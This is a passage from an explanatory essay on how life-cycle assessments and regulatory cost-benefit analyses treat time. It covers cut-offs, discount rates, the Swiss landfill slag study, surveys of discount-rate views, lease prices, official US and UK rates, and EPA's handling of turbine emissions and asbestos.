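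Analysts also disagree about when the 100 years begin. If they apply the standard factor to a gas released in year 99 of a building's life, they count its warming up to year 199. At a meeting of specialists in Zurich, Olivier Jolliet proposed a fixed end date instead (Hellweg and Frischknecht 2004, *Evaluation of Long-Term Impacts in LCA*). The warming from carbon dioxide released in year 20 would then count for 80 years, and carbon dioxide released in year 100 would not count at all.

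A fixed end date gives late emissions less weight, much as a discount rate does. Suppose, for simplicity, that the end date is 100 years away and the gas causes equal warming every year. A release in year 50 then counts for half as much as a release today, which is equivalent to a discount rate of 1.4% a year. A release in year 80 counts for a fifth as much (2.0%), and one in year 99 for a hundredth (4.8%). The equivalent rate rises with the delay, whereas economists' arguments about uncertain growth support a declining rate. Lueddeckens and colleagues found the same conflict across the LCA literature. Many authors treat a cut-off as a form of discounting in which the rate jumps from zero to infinity, yet no author who varies the discount rate over time has it rise.

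A fixed end date also makes the assessment easier to game. A company could store carbon dioxide underground until the year after the count stops, then release it and still report the emission as avoided.

### The line at 100 years

Databases often separate short-term emissions from long-term emissions, which occur more than 100 years after the activity that causes them. The Swiss database ecoinvent, for example, models landfills over 100 years and over about 60,000 years, the estimated time until Switzerland's next ice age. Gabor Doka told the Zurich meeting that long-term emissions matter a great deal for waste disposal and little for most other processes. Disposal accounts for less than 10% of the total environmental impact of incinerated polyethylene, but over 40% of that of landfilled PVC.

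Hellweg and colleagues point out that a cut-off at 100 years is almost the reverse of what ethicists recommend. Discounting within one generation is widely accepted, but pure time preference between generations is not. The cut-off keeps a harm in 40 years at full weight and discounts only the harm to later generations.

Life-cycle assessments class an emission as short-term or long-term by when it happens, which may be long before anyone falls ill. Ruedi Müller-Wenk illustrated this with gases that destroy ozone. A gas takes about three years to reach the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks it up over another 3 to 100 years, depending on the compound. The thinner ozone layer then lets through more ultraviolet radiation, and people's exposure builds up over decades. The resulting skin cancers appear between a few years and more than a century after the release. All of them come from a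 short-term emission, so an analyst who ignores long-term emissions may still count some cancers that occur after year 100.

### Metals that never break down

Metals are harder to assess because, unlike most organic pollutants, they do not decompose. Analysts estimate how toxic a release is with a fate model, which tracks how a substance moves between air, water, soil and sediment and how long people or wildlife are exposed to it. In *Priority assessment of toxic substances in life cycle assessment III*, Huijbregts, Guinée and Reijnders (2001) found that the toxicity scores of metals can differ by up to 6.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about three million, depending on the model's time horizon.

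Slow removal explains much of the difference between scores for a 100-year horizon and an infinite one. If a soil loses 0.01% of its copper each year, the average copper atom stays for 10,000 years, and a 100-year horizon captures only about 1% of the exposure. The gap is wider if the metal takes more than a century to reach the place where it does harm. For some releases to rivers and lakes, however, the two horizons give similar scores.

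Some developers of impact methods disliked the size of these long-term scores and added what Hellweg and colleagues call fictitious removal rates. If a model assumes that 1% of the metal disappears every year, half is gone after 69 years, and the calculation is practically identical to discounting at 1%. Some removal is real, such as when mud buries metal on the seabed, and a model should include a measured rate for it. An invented rate is a judgment about how much later harm matters, but readers can easily mistake it for a fact about chemistry.

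Some late emissions also deserve a lower score for physical reasons. A landfill that leaks a kilogram of zinc over several thousand years produces very low concentrations, which may do less damage than a kilogram released at once. A conventional LCA adds up the emissions over the whole period, so it can overstate their toxicity, as Bakas and colleagues have shown for landfills. Correcting this mistake lowers the score without assuming that later victims matter less.

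Uranium mining raises the same problem over longer periods. Mills that extract uranium from ore leave behind tailings, a fine waste that contains thorium-230. The thorium decays into radium and then into radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. *Life Cycle Inventories for the Nuclear and Natural Gas Energy Systems* (Dones et al., 2005) estimated the long-term radon emissions with a simplified model that stopped after one half-life of thorium-230, about 75,000 years. Lueddeckens and colleagues object that Dones and colleagues gave no reason for leaving out the other half of the emissions.

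For a rough calculation, suppose that radon escapes in proportion to the remaining thorium, that nobody covers or moves the tailings, and that the small amount of leftover uranium can be ignored. A cut-off at one half-life then includes 50% of the radon, and a cut-off at 100 years includes about 0.09%. Discounting at 1% a year with no cut-off also leaves about 0.09%. An analyst could therefore reject cut-offs on principle, choose a discount rate that sounds very low, and still give the tailings less than a five-hundredth of the weight that Dones and colleagues gave them.

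### A Swiss landfill at different discount rates

The most detailed test of discounting in LCA is the case study by Hellweg and colleagues. Incinerating 1 kg of average Swiss household waste leaves about 200 g of slag, which goes to a landfill. Some newer treatment technologies prevent the slag from leaking metals later, but they use more energy now. To decide whether these technologies are worthwhile, an analyst has to compare pollution today with pollution over thousands of years.

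The authors used a geochemical model to estimate how much cadmium and copper would reach the groundwater each year. They then converted the metal into "ecopoints" with a Swiss method in which an extra gram does more damage if the water is already polluted. This meant that they also had to estimate how polluted Swiss groundwater would be in the distant future. They wrote three scenarios:

- **Trend** continues the developments of the time and allows for metals becoming scarce.
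- **Free Market** is an environmental worst case, in which the use of cadmium and copper rises and then stays constant.
- **New Values** assumes that society drastically reduces its use of heavy metals.

Finally, they discounted the yearly scores at rates between −10% and +10%, though they considered only −1% to +1% plausible if pure time preference is zero and the scenarios already account for uncertainty. The ranges below cover the different assumptions about background pollution. For the rest of the system, the lower figure includes a credit for the energy the incinerator produces.

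| Source of impact, per kg of waste | Ecopoints without discounting | Ecopoints at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Cadmium from the landfill | 210 to 8,100 | 2 to 6 |
| Copper from the landfill | 4,000 to 14 million | 19 to 42 |
| Rest of the incineration system | 590 to 1,120 | 590 to 1,120 |

Without discounting, the two metals together score at least 3.8 times as much as everything else, including the incinerator's chimney, transport and the disposal of filter ash. At a 1% discount rate, they score at most 8% as much. Discounting at 1% would therefore shift an engineer's attention from the slag to the incinerator.

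The ranking reverses because the two systems pollute at such different times. Most of the incineration system's emissions are immediate and keep almost all their weight. The landfill begins to leak strongly only after about 1,000 years, when a 1% discount rate has reduced the weight of a harm to one part in 21,000. Even at 0.1%, a harm in year 1,000 loses almost two-thirds of its weight, and a harm in year 5,000 loses more than 99%.

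Discounting also conceals how uncertain the future is. The highest copper score is 3,500 times the lowest without discounting, but only about twice the lowest at a discount rate of 1%. The range narrows because discounting removes nearly all the weight from the years in which the scenarios differ, even though the future of Swiss groundwater is no easier to predict. Someone who looked only at the discounted scores could wrongly conclude that the long-term evidence is quite precise.

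The figure of 14 million should not be taken too literally, because it depends on the ecopoint method, which the authors called obsolete and chose because its simple formula made the calculation easier. If they had used a method in which damage is proportional to emissions, the three scenarios would have had the same score. Discounting has the same effect under any method, because it reduces the weight of a harm in year 1,000 to the same tiny fraction of its original value.

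A 1% discount rate has much less effect over shorter periods. Lueddeckens and colleagues contrast the landfill with a study of a Volkswagen Golf over 11 years, in which discounting the car's greenhouse gas emissions at 1% made almost no difference and discounting at 10% reduced them by 36%. A harm 40 years away falls between these two cases and keeps two-thirds of its weight at 1%, so the landfill result doesn't show that every positive discount rate would make it negligible. A 20-year horizon, however, would exclude it completely.

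### Three rates and three outlooks

Hellweg and colleagues advise analysts who assess long-term effects to try at least three discount rates: zero, a slightly positive rate and a slightly negative one. If the conclusion changes with the rate, analysts should explain their choice of rate in detail. Hellweg and colleagues include a negative rate because the compensation people demand may grow faster than the money invested to pay it.

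This is sensible advice, although a constant negative rate is hard to interpret over thousands of years. At −1%, a harm in year 1,000 counts for about 23,000 times as much as the same harm today, and a harm in year 2,000 for over 500 million times as much. The total then depends mostly on the year the model stops. A negative rate is more informative over 40 years, where −1% raises the weight of a harm by about half.

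Other analysts offer a choice of complete outlooks taken from cultural theory, which sorts people by their attitudes to nature, risk and society. The individualist trusts markets and expects nature to recover, the hierarchist regards later generations as equally important and trusts careful management, and the egalitarian prefers precaution. According to Lueddeckens and colleagues, the widely used impact method ReCiPe counts warming over 20 years for the individualist, 100 years for the hierarchist and an unlimited period for the egalitarian. Cultural theory also includes a fatalist, whom LCA practitioners usually leave out because fatalists would ignore most future damage.

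Hellweg and colleagues suggest what each type would conclude about the landfill. An individualist would discount at the market rate of 5% to 7% or more, ignore everything after about 200 years, and see no reason to pay for better slag treatment. A hierarchist would choose a rate at or near zero. An egalitarian would choose zero or a negative rate. Because a negative rate gives later harm more weight, an egalitarian might reject even melting the slag into glass, which leaks more slowly and so postpones the harm. Only recovering the metals would satisfy this person.

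The labels are useful because they make the choice visible. But Lueddeckens and colleagues warn that people choosing from a scale tend to pick the middle, so many analysts will choose the hierarchist perspective without much thought, which in ReCiPe again means a 100-year horizon.

### What practitioners agree on

The specialists who met in Zurich in May 2004 agreed that LCA should include long-term impacts ("if not LCA, what else?") and that analysts should list long-term emissions separately from short-term ones. They also thought forecasts of future environmental conditions should be consistent and come from approved sources. They could not agree on whether a short-term and a long-term impact of the same size should have the same weight.

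Hellweg and Frischknecht report that those who favoured giving later impacts less weight mentioned that the near future feels closer and that uncertainty grows with time. The first reason is pure time preference. The second is stronger, but Doka thought that the uncertainty about long-term emissions was comparable to other uncertainties in waste studies, such as what the waste contains, and analysts do not exclude waste because they are unsure of its contents.

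The philosopher Anton Leist suggested a moral reason for a cutoff at around 100 years. He argued that we can have social relationships with roughly the next three generations and therefore owe them a fair share of welfare. In his view, we don't owe this to people further in the future, though we may still have a duty not to harm them. His argument therefore gives little support for ignoring landfill leaks after the cutoff, because poisoning groundwater is a harm.

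Listing the two kinds of emissions separately is a good compromise, because readers can then apply whatever weights they prefer. Hauschild and colleagues later made a similar proposal for toxic substances. They would assess the first 100 years in the usual way and report what remains afterwards separately, as "stored toxicity".

The disagreement remained fourteen years after the Zurich meeting. Lueddeckens and colleagues searched for papers published up to December 2018 that offered a solution to a problem with time in LCA. They narrowed more than 10,000 search results to 43 papers and found another 17 through their references. They found a consensus that assessments become more accurate when analysts record the dates of emissions and use time-dependent conversion factors, but no consensus on how long the time horizon should be or whether to discount.

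Supporters of a short horizon argued that it reflects urgent problems and political targets, avoids speculation about future technology, and gives people credit for acting now. Supporters of a long horizon replied that a short one treats later generations unfairly and encourages companies to postpone pollution until after the horizon ends. Some of these arguments are factual and others are about which behaviour an assessment should reward, which may be why more research has not settled the matter.

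Analysts can sometimes rank options without choosing a time horizon. Dyckhoff and Kasah proposed a "time-dominance principle", under which analysts first discard any option that is worse than another at every horizon. Suppose product A causes 10 units of harm in its first century and 20 later, while product B causes 15 and 40, with the harm in each period spread evenly. A is better wherever the analyst stops counting. It is also better at every positive discount rate, because discounting gives relatively more weight to the early years, when A already has the lower total. Analysts cannot use the principle to settle the Swiss slag case, because the cleaner technology does more harm now and less later.

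### Discounting only in the decision

In their later paper, Lueddeckens and colleagues try to end the dispute by keeping discounting out of the assessment and leaving it to the decision-maker. They compare the assessor to a car seller, who tells the customer what inspections and spare parts will cost each year but does not discount those costs, because the seller does not know what else the customer could do with the money.

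The separation prevents an assessor from making a landfill look harmless by choosing a discount rate that the reader never sees. But it works only if the assessor supplies the dates, and a conventional LCA gives a single undated total for each type of impact. Because the assessor still has to choose a time horizon, Lueddeckens and colleagues recommend a long one and think that any time preference should enter later, through the discount rate.

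A more serious difficulty is that the car buyer pays the later costs personally, whereas most of the people who drink from polluted groundwater had no part in the decision. Lueddeckens and colleagues rely on a model published by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937, which describes someone comparing their own benefits at different times. They reply that decisions without time preference are unrealistic. A farmer on rented land, for example, will not spend much on improving the soil for the next tenant. That is probably how the farmer would behave, but it does not show that the next tenant's loss is unimportant.

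They suggest one way to include other people. Companies often base their discount rate on the average cost of the money that shareholders and lenders provide. An environmental discount rate could similarly treat a company's own right to pollute as its capital and any pollution beyond that as a debt to others, especially later generations. They leave the details to future research, including how to decide what interest the company owes to people who have not been born.

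### Dynamic and time-explicit assessment

Most LCA calculations lose the dates that discounting requires. *Addressing temporal considerations in life cycle assessment* (Beloin-Saint-Pierre, Albers and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a "snapshot" of potential impacts. Dynamic LCA keeps the dates, so an analyst might record that a factory emits carbon dioxide in 2030 and a demolition crew releases more in 2090, then calculate the effects of each release separately.

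Diepers, Müller and Jakobs (2026), in *bw_timex*, distinguish dynamic LCA from prospective LCA, which models how technology will change. Dynamic studies usually assume that technology stays the same, while prospective studies usually look at a single future year. Time-explicit LCA combines the two by modelling each process at its own date, with the technology of that date. *Time-explicit life cycle assessment* (Müller, Diepers and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general framework, and the 2026 paper presents free software that does the calculation.

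Suppose a house finished in 2030 needs new windows after 30 years. The analyst first assigns a time lag to each process, such as one year between making the new glass and installing it. The software adds up the lags along the supply chain and dates the glass production to 2059. It then links the factory to a database for that period, in which the electricity may be much cleaner than in 2030. Finally, the analyst converts the dated emissions into environmental impacts, using either ordinary factors or factors that depend on the year of release. In a conventional LCA, the analyst would have modeled the 2059 factory with today's electricity.

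A life-cycle assessment (LCA) that accounts for the timing of emissions can still depend on a fixed time horizon. France's RE2020 building regulation requires a partly dynamic LCA, in which analysts know when builders install and replace materials but not when every supplier's emissions occurred. *Revised dynamic climate change impact assessment for life cycle assessment* (2026) proposes "delay factors" for such cases, which adjust the climate impact of an emission according to its timing. If analysts derive these factors by counting warming only up to a chosen end date, emissions in later decades lose weight, just as they would under Jolliet's proposal.

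Practice also differs widely between studies. *A joint conceptual and computational structure for dynamic and prospective LCA* (Sporchia, Schaubroeck and Pizzol, 2026) still has to clarify what "dynamic" and "prospective" mean. *From static to dynamic* (de Jong, Corona and colleagues, 2026), a review of products made from plants and other biological materials, concludes that dynamic LCA represents delayed emissions better, but that approaches vary widely and the benefit depends on the case. *How prospective LCA handles time in circularity-oriented assessments* (Toniolo, 2026) identifies four ways in which studies of recycling and reuse arrange time, some with separate snapshots and others with a continuous path.

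Companies have a reason to like the dynamic approach because it often produces lower scores than a conventional LCA. A lower score may be more accurate, for instance if it reflects cleaner electricity or lower pollutant concentrations, or it may be lower only because the analyst's horizon ends soon after the emission. Readers need to see the dates and the horizon to tell which.

The models are most useful for finding out whether a conclusion depends on such choices. In *Battery electric vehicles show the lowest carbon footprints among passenger cars*, Šimaitis, Lupton and colleagues (2025) compared types of car under four possible paths for the world's energy system, with warming of between 1.5 and 3 °C. Battery electric cars had a lower carbon footprint than hybrids, plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell cars in all 5,000 cases, so a buyer who wants the smallest footprint need not know which of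 the four paths the world will follow. The conclusion about the Swiss slag does depend on the discount rate, since moving from 0% to 1% changes which part of the system looks worst. Better measurements could narrow the range of 4,000 to 14 million ecopoints for copper, but they would not help choose between the two rates. That choice depends partly on how the economy will grow and partly on what we owe to people who will drink the water thousands of years from now.

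## What surveys, markets and government rules say about the discount rate

Economists have looked for a discount rate by surveying experts and the public, studying what people pay for property that lasts for centuries, and consulting government rules. Opinions and prices are evidence of what people believe and do, but they don't establish what people owe to later generations without a further argument.

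### Surveys of economists and philosophers

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used replies from 2,160 economists on what real interest rate they would apply to the costs and benefits of limiting climate change. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3% and an average of almost 4%. He then applied his earlier method of averaging present values, which gives a discount rate that declines as the time horizon lengthens. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, put the resulting rate at 4% over one year, 3.3% over 30 years, 2.4% over 100 years and 1.3% over 400 years.

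This method gives economists who favor high discount rates little influence over the distant future's value. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) calls this intuitive, on the grounds that such people have essentially no interest in what happens then. But an economist who answers 7% does have an opinion about the year 2126, which is that it should count for very little. A majority vote would have produced the median rate of 3% at every date, making a harm of 100 units in 100 years worth 5 units today, compared with 9 under Weitzman's method.

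Freeman and Groom also think the question was ambiguous. Some economists may have answered with a moral judgment about later generations, and others with a forecast of interest rates. Asking more people improves a forecast, because individual errors partly cancel out, but it does not shrink a moral disagreement. If all the answers were forecasts, and the economists shared so much information that they counted as only 12 independent forecasters, the rate over 400 years would still be 72% of the short-term rate. Under Weitzman's method it is 32%, and the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide is three times as high. The choice of method matters much less over 40 years, when a harm of 100 units is worth 29 by Weitzman's method and about 20 at a flat 4%.

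In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked a smaller group more precise questions. They identified 627 economists with relevant publications in leading journals, and 185 gave numerical answers. Each recommended a discount rate for public projects with effects over more than 100 years, leaving aside the project's riskiness, and gave a figure for each part of the Ramsey rule. The median recommendation was 2% and the average 2.3%. Answers ranged from 0% to 10%, but over three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable.

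Most of these economists find a rate of 2% acceptable, but for different reasons. If they had simply put their own figures into the Ramsey rule, the average would have been 3.5%. Those who commented on uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 percentage points lower than the others, and those who commented on environmental scarcity recommended rates about one point lower. They disagreed most about what the rate is for. The results imply that an economist who relies entirely on market returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relies entirely on justice towards later generations.

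Philosophers who gave numbers recommended similar rates. For *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues sent the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written on discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 15 answered any question with a number. Their average recommendation was 2.3%, the same as the economists', and all but one found 2% acceptable. The two groups differed more over pure time preference, which 64% of the philosophers and 25% of the economists set at zero.

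Fifteen people is a small sample, and the philosophers who declined to give a number may have been the ones who object to discounting most. Many of the comments favoured other ethical approaches over adding up well-being. One philosopher would set η at zero for wrongful harm to later generations, such as climate change, and at 1.5 for everything else. With no pure time preference, that would mean not discounting wrongful harm at all. The journal version of the study has a fairer title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023).

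The expert surveys are most useful on factual matters such as economic growth, where economists know more than most people. They are weaker evidence about the moral question of pure time preference, and the people who will bear the later harm took no part in them.

### Lives now or lives later

Members of the public seem far more impatient, at least when asked in a certain way. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. A typical question described two pollution programmes that cost the same. One would save 100 lives now and the other 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewer then changed the numbers and asked again. For the median respondent, saving one life today was as good as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. The implied discount rate was 17% over five years, 7% over 25 and just under 4% over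 100.

Some answers were far from the median. Given the choice between saving 100 people today and 4,000 people in 25 years, 38% chose the 100. At the other extreme, about a tenth of respondents preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

The respondents' reasons make the public's agreement with discounting lives less comforting than Cropper and her co-authors found it. In one of the surveys, 31% of those who always chose to save lives today said that technology would provide other ways to save people later. They may have valued later lives just as much but doubted that the later victims would die without the programme. Cropper and her co-authors acknowledge that these respondents may not have been answering the intended question. Another 15% said that the future was uncertain.

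Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, tested several versions of such questions on 401 people and found that the answers differed dramatically between versions. In one version, respondents chose between a programme that saved 300 lives in their own generation and one that saved 100 in each of three generations, and 80% chose the second.

Perhaps they just liked equal shares. Graham, Bland and Cookson (2017), in *Do people favour policies that protect future generations?*, checked this in a survey of nearly 10,000 British adults. In one version, every policy saved six million lives in total, but none divided them equally:

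| Policy | Own generation | Children's generation | Grandchildren's generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million |
| B | none | 3 million | 3 million |
| C | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |

Fewer than a quarter of people chose A and 51% chose C, although anyone who discounts later lives at any positive rate should choose A. At 3.5% a year, with 30 years between generations, C is worth little more than half as much as A. People favoured their own generation somewhat more often when the policies prevented floods instead of deaths, but still only about three in ten did so.

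Neither wording is neutral, because "in 25 years" can lead people to think about new technology and broken promises, and "your grandchildren's generation" about their own family. Even so, the British result undermines the claim that voters plainly want governments to discount later lives, a claim that some economists have used to defend pure time preference.

Answers to questions about money are no more stable. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, describe an experiment where people named the sum in 30 years that would be as good as $100 today. The median answer was $10,000, which implies a discount rate of 17%. When people instead named the sum today that would be as good as $100 in 30 years, the median was $50, which implies 2.3%. Frederick and his colleagues suspect that many measured rates mainly reflect inflation, doubts about getting paid and expectations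 of being richer later, and that pure time preference might be zero once researchers removed these influences.

### What people pay for the distant future

Real purchases avoid the problem of hypothetical questions, but the discount rates they imply also vary widely. Frederick and colleagues report that when American households chose between cheaper appliances and more efficient ones, their choices implied rates of 17% to 20% for air conditioners and 243% for electric water heaters. Many buyers probably did not know how much electricity they would save. The US military provided a better test when it offered departing staff either a lump sum or yearly payments, for example $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years. Over 90% of enlisted personnel took the lump sum, although the yearly payments were worth more at any discount rate below about 17.5% and the market interest rate was 7%.

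In 2015 the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel used home prices in Britain and Singapore to study discounting over much longer periods. Some people in these countries own their homes permanently, as a freehold, while others buy a lease of between 99 and 999 years, after which the home goes back to the landlord. A freehold and a 100-year lease on identical flats provide the same housing for the first century, so the difference in price is what buyers pay today for housing after that.

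If buyers discount at a rate r and expect rents to grow at g a year, the share of a freehold's value that lies beyond year T is roughly

share = 1 / (1 + r − g)^T

Giglio and his co-authors found that 100-year leases sold for over 10% less than comparable freeholds, and they concluded that buyers discount income more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year. If a 100-year lease costs 15% less than the freehold, for example, the discount rate exceeds rent growth by about 1.9 percentage points, so if rents grow at 0.7% a year, the discount rate is 2.6%. At a discount rate of 7%, the lease would be only about 0.2% cheaper than the freehold.

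The calculation is not very sensitive to the exact price gap, since a gap of 10% in the example would raise the rate only to 3.0%. Expected rent growth matters more, because an error of one percentage point in that estimate changes the discount rate by one percentage point.

Economists have also questioned whether the price gap measures only the value of later years. Leases involve ground rents and disputes with landlords, which lower their price and would make the estimated discount rate too low. Comparing 100-year leases with leases of many centuries reduces this problem, because the longer leases have similar drawbacks. Since 1993, British leaseholders in flats have generally had a right to buy an extension. If extensions are cheap, a short lease is worth more than its remaining years alone, so the price gap is too small and the estimated rate too high. Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt avoided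 the effect of this right by studying London sales from before the law changed, and they too found low rates for distant years.

Rental income is also risky, and investors usually want a higher return for taking risks. Giglio and other economists argued in later work on climate change that a safeguard that helps most when things go badly is more like insurance and should have a lower discount rate than housing. By that argument, 2.6% is too high for much spending on disaster prevention.

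The prices are good evidence that some people pay for benefits a century away, but little evidence that they care about later generations. A buyer who never thinks about 2126 will still pay extra for a freehold if he expects the next buyer to do the same, and that buyer may be thinking only of the one after. The owner also receives the money from the sale, whereas someone who pays to prevent harm to strangers receives nothing. Discounting such harm at 2.6% would again require a fund that reaches the victims.

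### Official discount rates

Governments set discount rates by rule while this debate continues. The US rule is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. Under the 2003 version, which the office restored in 2025, agencies should use both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate is based on the return on government bonds, and the 7% rate on the average pre-tax return on private capital. The short-lived 2023 version used 2%, the average inflation-adjusted return on ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years. The office also once proposed a 10% rate for deaths from asbestos.

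In *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, Milford, an engineer who has advised EPA, objects to using a 7% discount rate for health benefits because a private cost of capital is a poor measure of what the public gains from a lower risk of illness. A high rate also reduces a rule's estimated benefits more than its costs, because companies start paying as soon as the rule takes effect and many of the illnesses it prevents would have come much later. According to Nesje and colleagues, when the first Trump administration raised the rate from 3% to 7%, the official estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide fell by a factor of seven.

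The Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for judging public spending, sets a discount rate that starts at 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe or similar upheaval, and 2% for economic growth. The rate falls to 3% after 30 years and then in steps to 1% after 300 years. For risks to life and health, the manual leaves out the growth term and starts at 1.5%, on the grounds that an injury does not matter less because the victim is richer. In 2025 the Treasury announced that outside experts would review the discount rate.

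| Official rule | Yearly rate | Value today of 100 units of harm in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, lower rate | 3% | 31 |
| US, 2003 version, higher rate | 7% | 7 |
| US, 2023 version (withdrawn) | 2% | 45 |
| UK, standard rate | 3.5%, then 3% after 30 years | 27 |
| UK, life and health | 1.5%, slightly less after 30 years | 56 |

A British official could therefore justify spending about eight times as much to prevent the same illness in 40 years as an American official who discounts at 7%. The UK's separate rate for health accounts for much more of this difference than its declining schedule, which lowers the rate only for the last ten of the 40 years.

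### The 2026 turbine rule

The discount rate does not matter if the analyst gives the benefit no value. In January 2026 EPA issued new emission standards for stationary combustion turbines, some of which generate power for data centres. It estimated the rule's cost to industry in dollars and the tonnes of nitrogen oxides the rule would prevent. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone and fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease. EPA described these effects in words but, contrary to its long-standing practice, gave no dollar value for avoiding them. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision.

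An unquantified benefit can easily count as zero. Suppose a strict standard costs $36 million a year and a weak one $12 million. If the analysis puts only these costs in dollars, the weak standard looks $24 million a year better, however many people the strict one would save. Leaving out a benefit reduces its value more than any discount rate would, because even preventing an asthma attack next week adds nothing to the total.

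Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that critics have misread the change. The law firm points out that the law requires EPA to base these standards on the best demonstrated technology, taking its cost into account, but does not require it to weigh that cost against health benefits in dollars. The dollar comparison comes from presidential orders, which courts do not enforce. So EPA did not set the turbine limits by valuing health at zero. But the firm agrees that the change matters for how EPA sets its priorities, and officials and voters who see dollar figures for only one side of the comparison may well draw the wrong conclusion.

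EPA is right that a single figure can look more certain than it is, but it had already addressed that problem in its 2024 proposal for the same turbines by reporting a low and a high result. Milford explains that these results used estimates of the risk of death from two large studies. Milford adds that EPA has since left out health benefits elsewhere. For example, when it proposed relaxing controls on ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, EPA estimated the industry's savings but not the harm from additional exposure.

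Even without a reliable estimate of a rule's benefit, an analyst can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. EPA has recently valued preventing one death at $12 million, so the strict standard in the example is worth its extra $24 million a year if it prevents at least two immediate deaths a year. If the deaths would occur 40 years later and their dollar value stayed the same, the standard would have to prevent between six and seven a year at a 3% discount rate, or 30 at 7%. Officials can then judge whether it could plausibly prevent that many. Milford also proposes that EPA report how many illnesses and deaths it expects a rule to prevent, and when, so that readers who reject the official discount rate can apply their own.

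## Asbestos: delayed disease and a thirteen-year benefit count

EPA had also left large benefits uncounted in an earlier case, that of asbestos, where most of the deaths would occur decades later. Asbestos is a natural mineral that resists heat and corrosion, and manufacturers have used it in insulation, cement, floor tiles and brake linings. EPA banned almost all uses of it in the United States in 1989, but a federal court overturned the ban in 1991, partly because of how EPA had treated time in its analysis.

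### How the fibres cause disease

Asbestos splits lengthwise into fibres thin enough to float in the air and travel deep into the lungs. The body cannot easily dissolve or remove the longest ones. When scavenger cells fail to engulf these fibres, the cells release chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue, and this can continue for as long as the fibres remain. Years of inflammation can scar the lungs and make breathing difficult, a disease called asbestosis. The inflammation also damages the DNA of nearby cells, which can lead to lung cancer, particularly in smokers. Some fibres reach the lining of the lungs or abdomen and cause mesothelioma, a cancer that is almost always fatal.

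*Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023), a legal history based on EPA's archives, puts the latency of asbestos diseases at 10 to 40 years. Mesothelioma tends to be the slowest and can take 50. The delay occurs partly because a cell usually needs several separate genetic changes to become cancerous. Someone who leaves an asbestos factory after five years still has the fibres in their lungs.

Asbestos fibres also do not decay. They do little harm inside an undamaged cement sheet, but drilling or demolition releases them. A ban on sales does not remove material already installed. Suppose a builder installs an asbestos ceiling in 1970, an electrician drills into it in 2030, and the electrician develops mesothelioma in 2065. The latency is 35 years, but the disease appears 95 years after the installation. An analyst in 1970 would have given that illness 6% of its full weight at a discount rate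 of 3%, and about one part in 8,600 at 10%, even though a warning to the electrician as late as 2029 would prevent it.

### Warnings, peak use and deaths

The US dates before 1989 in this short record come from Rothschild.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | British factory inspectors report that asbestos dust harms workers |
| 1930s | Evidence emerges of a higher cancer risk among US asbestos workers |
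| 1964 | A study finds high rates of mesothelioma and other cancers among New York insulation workers |
| 1973 | US consumption peaks |
| 1989 | EPA bans most uses, but a court overturns the ban two years later |
| 1999 | Britain bans white asbestos, having banned the blue and brown types in 1985 |
| 2005 | A ban takes effect across the European Union |
| 2024 | EPA bans the remaining US uses of white asbestos, also called chrysotile |

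American asbestos consumption peaked about four decades after the first evidence of cancer among American workers, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the scale of the harm.

Asbestos deaths have continued long after use declined. Britain's Health and Safety Executive still attributes about 5,000 deaths a year to past exposure. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded 2,479 mesothelioma deaths in 1999 and 2,597 in 2015, more than 40 years after consumption peaked. The total number of American deaths is much less certain, because a lung cancer caused by asbestos usually looks like one caused by smoking. When EPA proposed its ban in 1986, it cited estimates of 3,300 to 12,000 asbestos cancers a year, nearly all of them fatal. Rothschild cites a more recent estimate of over 40,000 deaths a year, based on a statistical model.

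### The dispute over a 10% discount rate

In 1984 EPA sent the White House budget office two draft rules that together would have banned nearly all uses of asbestos. The office, which had to approve major regulations, refused to release the drafts. Rothschild found that asbestos manufacturers and the Canadian embassy had lobbied against the ban, and that officials also disagreed about the economics. EPA had discounted the costs of the rules but not the cancers they would prevent. The budget office called this inconsistent and suggested discounting the cancers at 10% a year, which it described as the usual rate for investment decisions. Apparently no one had proposed such a high rate for an environmental rule before.

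EPA's staff refused, warning that discounting would greatly reduce the projected benefits. At 10%, a death 40 years after exposure counts about 2% as much as an immediate death, so a rule would have to prevent 45 such deaths to match preventing one immediate death. A high rate also distorts comparisons between hazards. If two chemicals kill the same number of people, one after 10 years and the other after 40, a 10% rate makes the faster one look 17 times as bad.

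The budget office had a point that an analyst who discounts costs but not benefits needs a reason for the difference. But consistency does not favour 10% over any other rate, and nobody was proposing to invest the savings on behalf of the future patients.

The dispute led to a congressional investigation under Representative John Dingell. In 1985 a House subcommittee reported that the budget office had unlawfully interfered, and recommended that EPA not discount over the latency period of diseases from chronic hazards. That would have stopped the 10% rate from reducing the estimated benefits of regulating slow-acting carcinogens. But the rule is broad because it also excludes a modest discount, which is easier to justify for latent harm to living people under Revesz's distinction.

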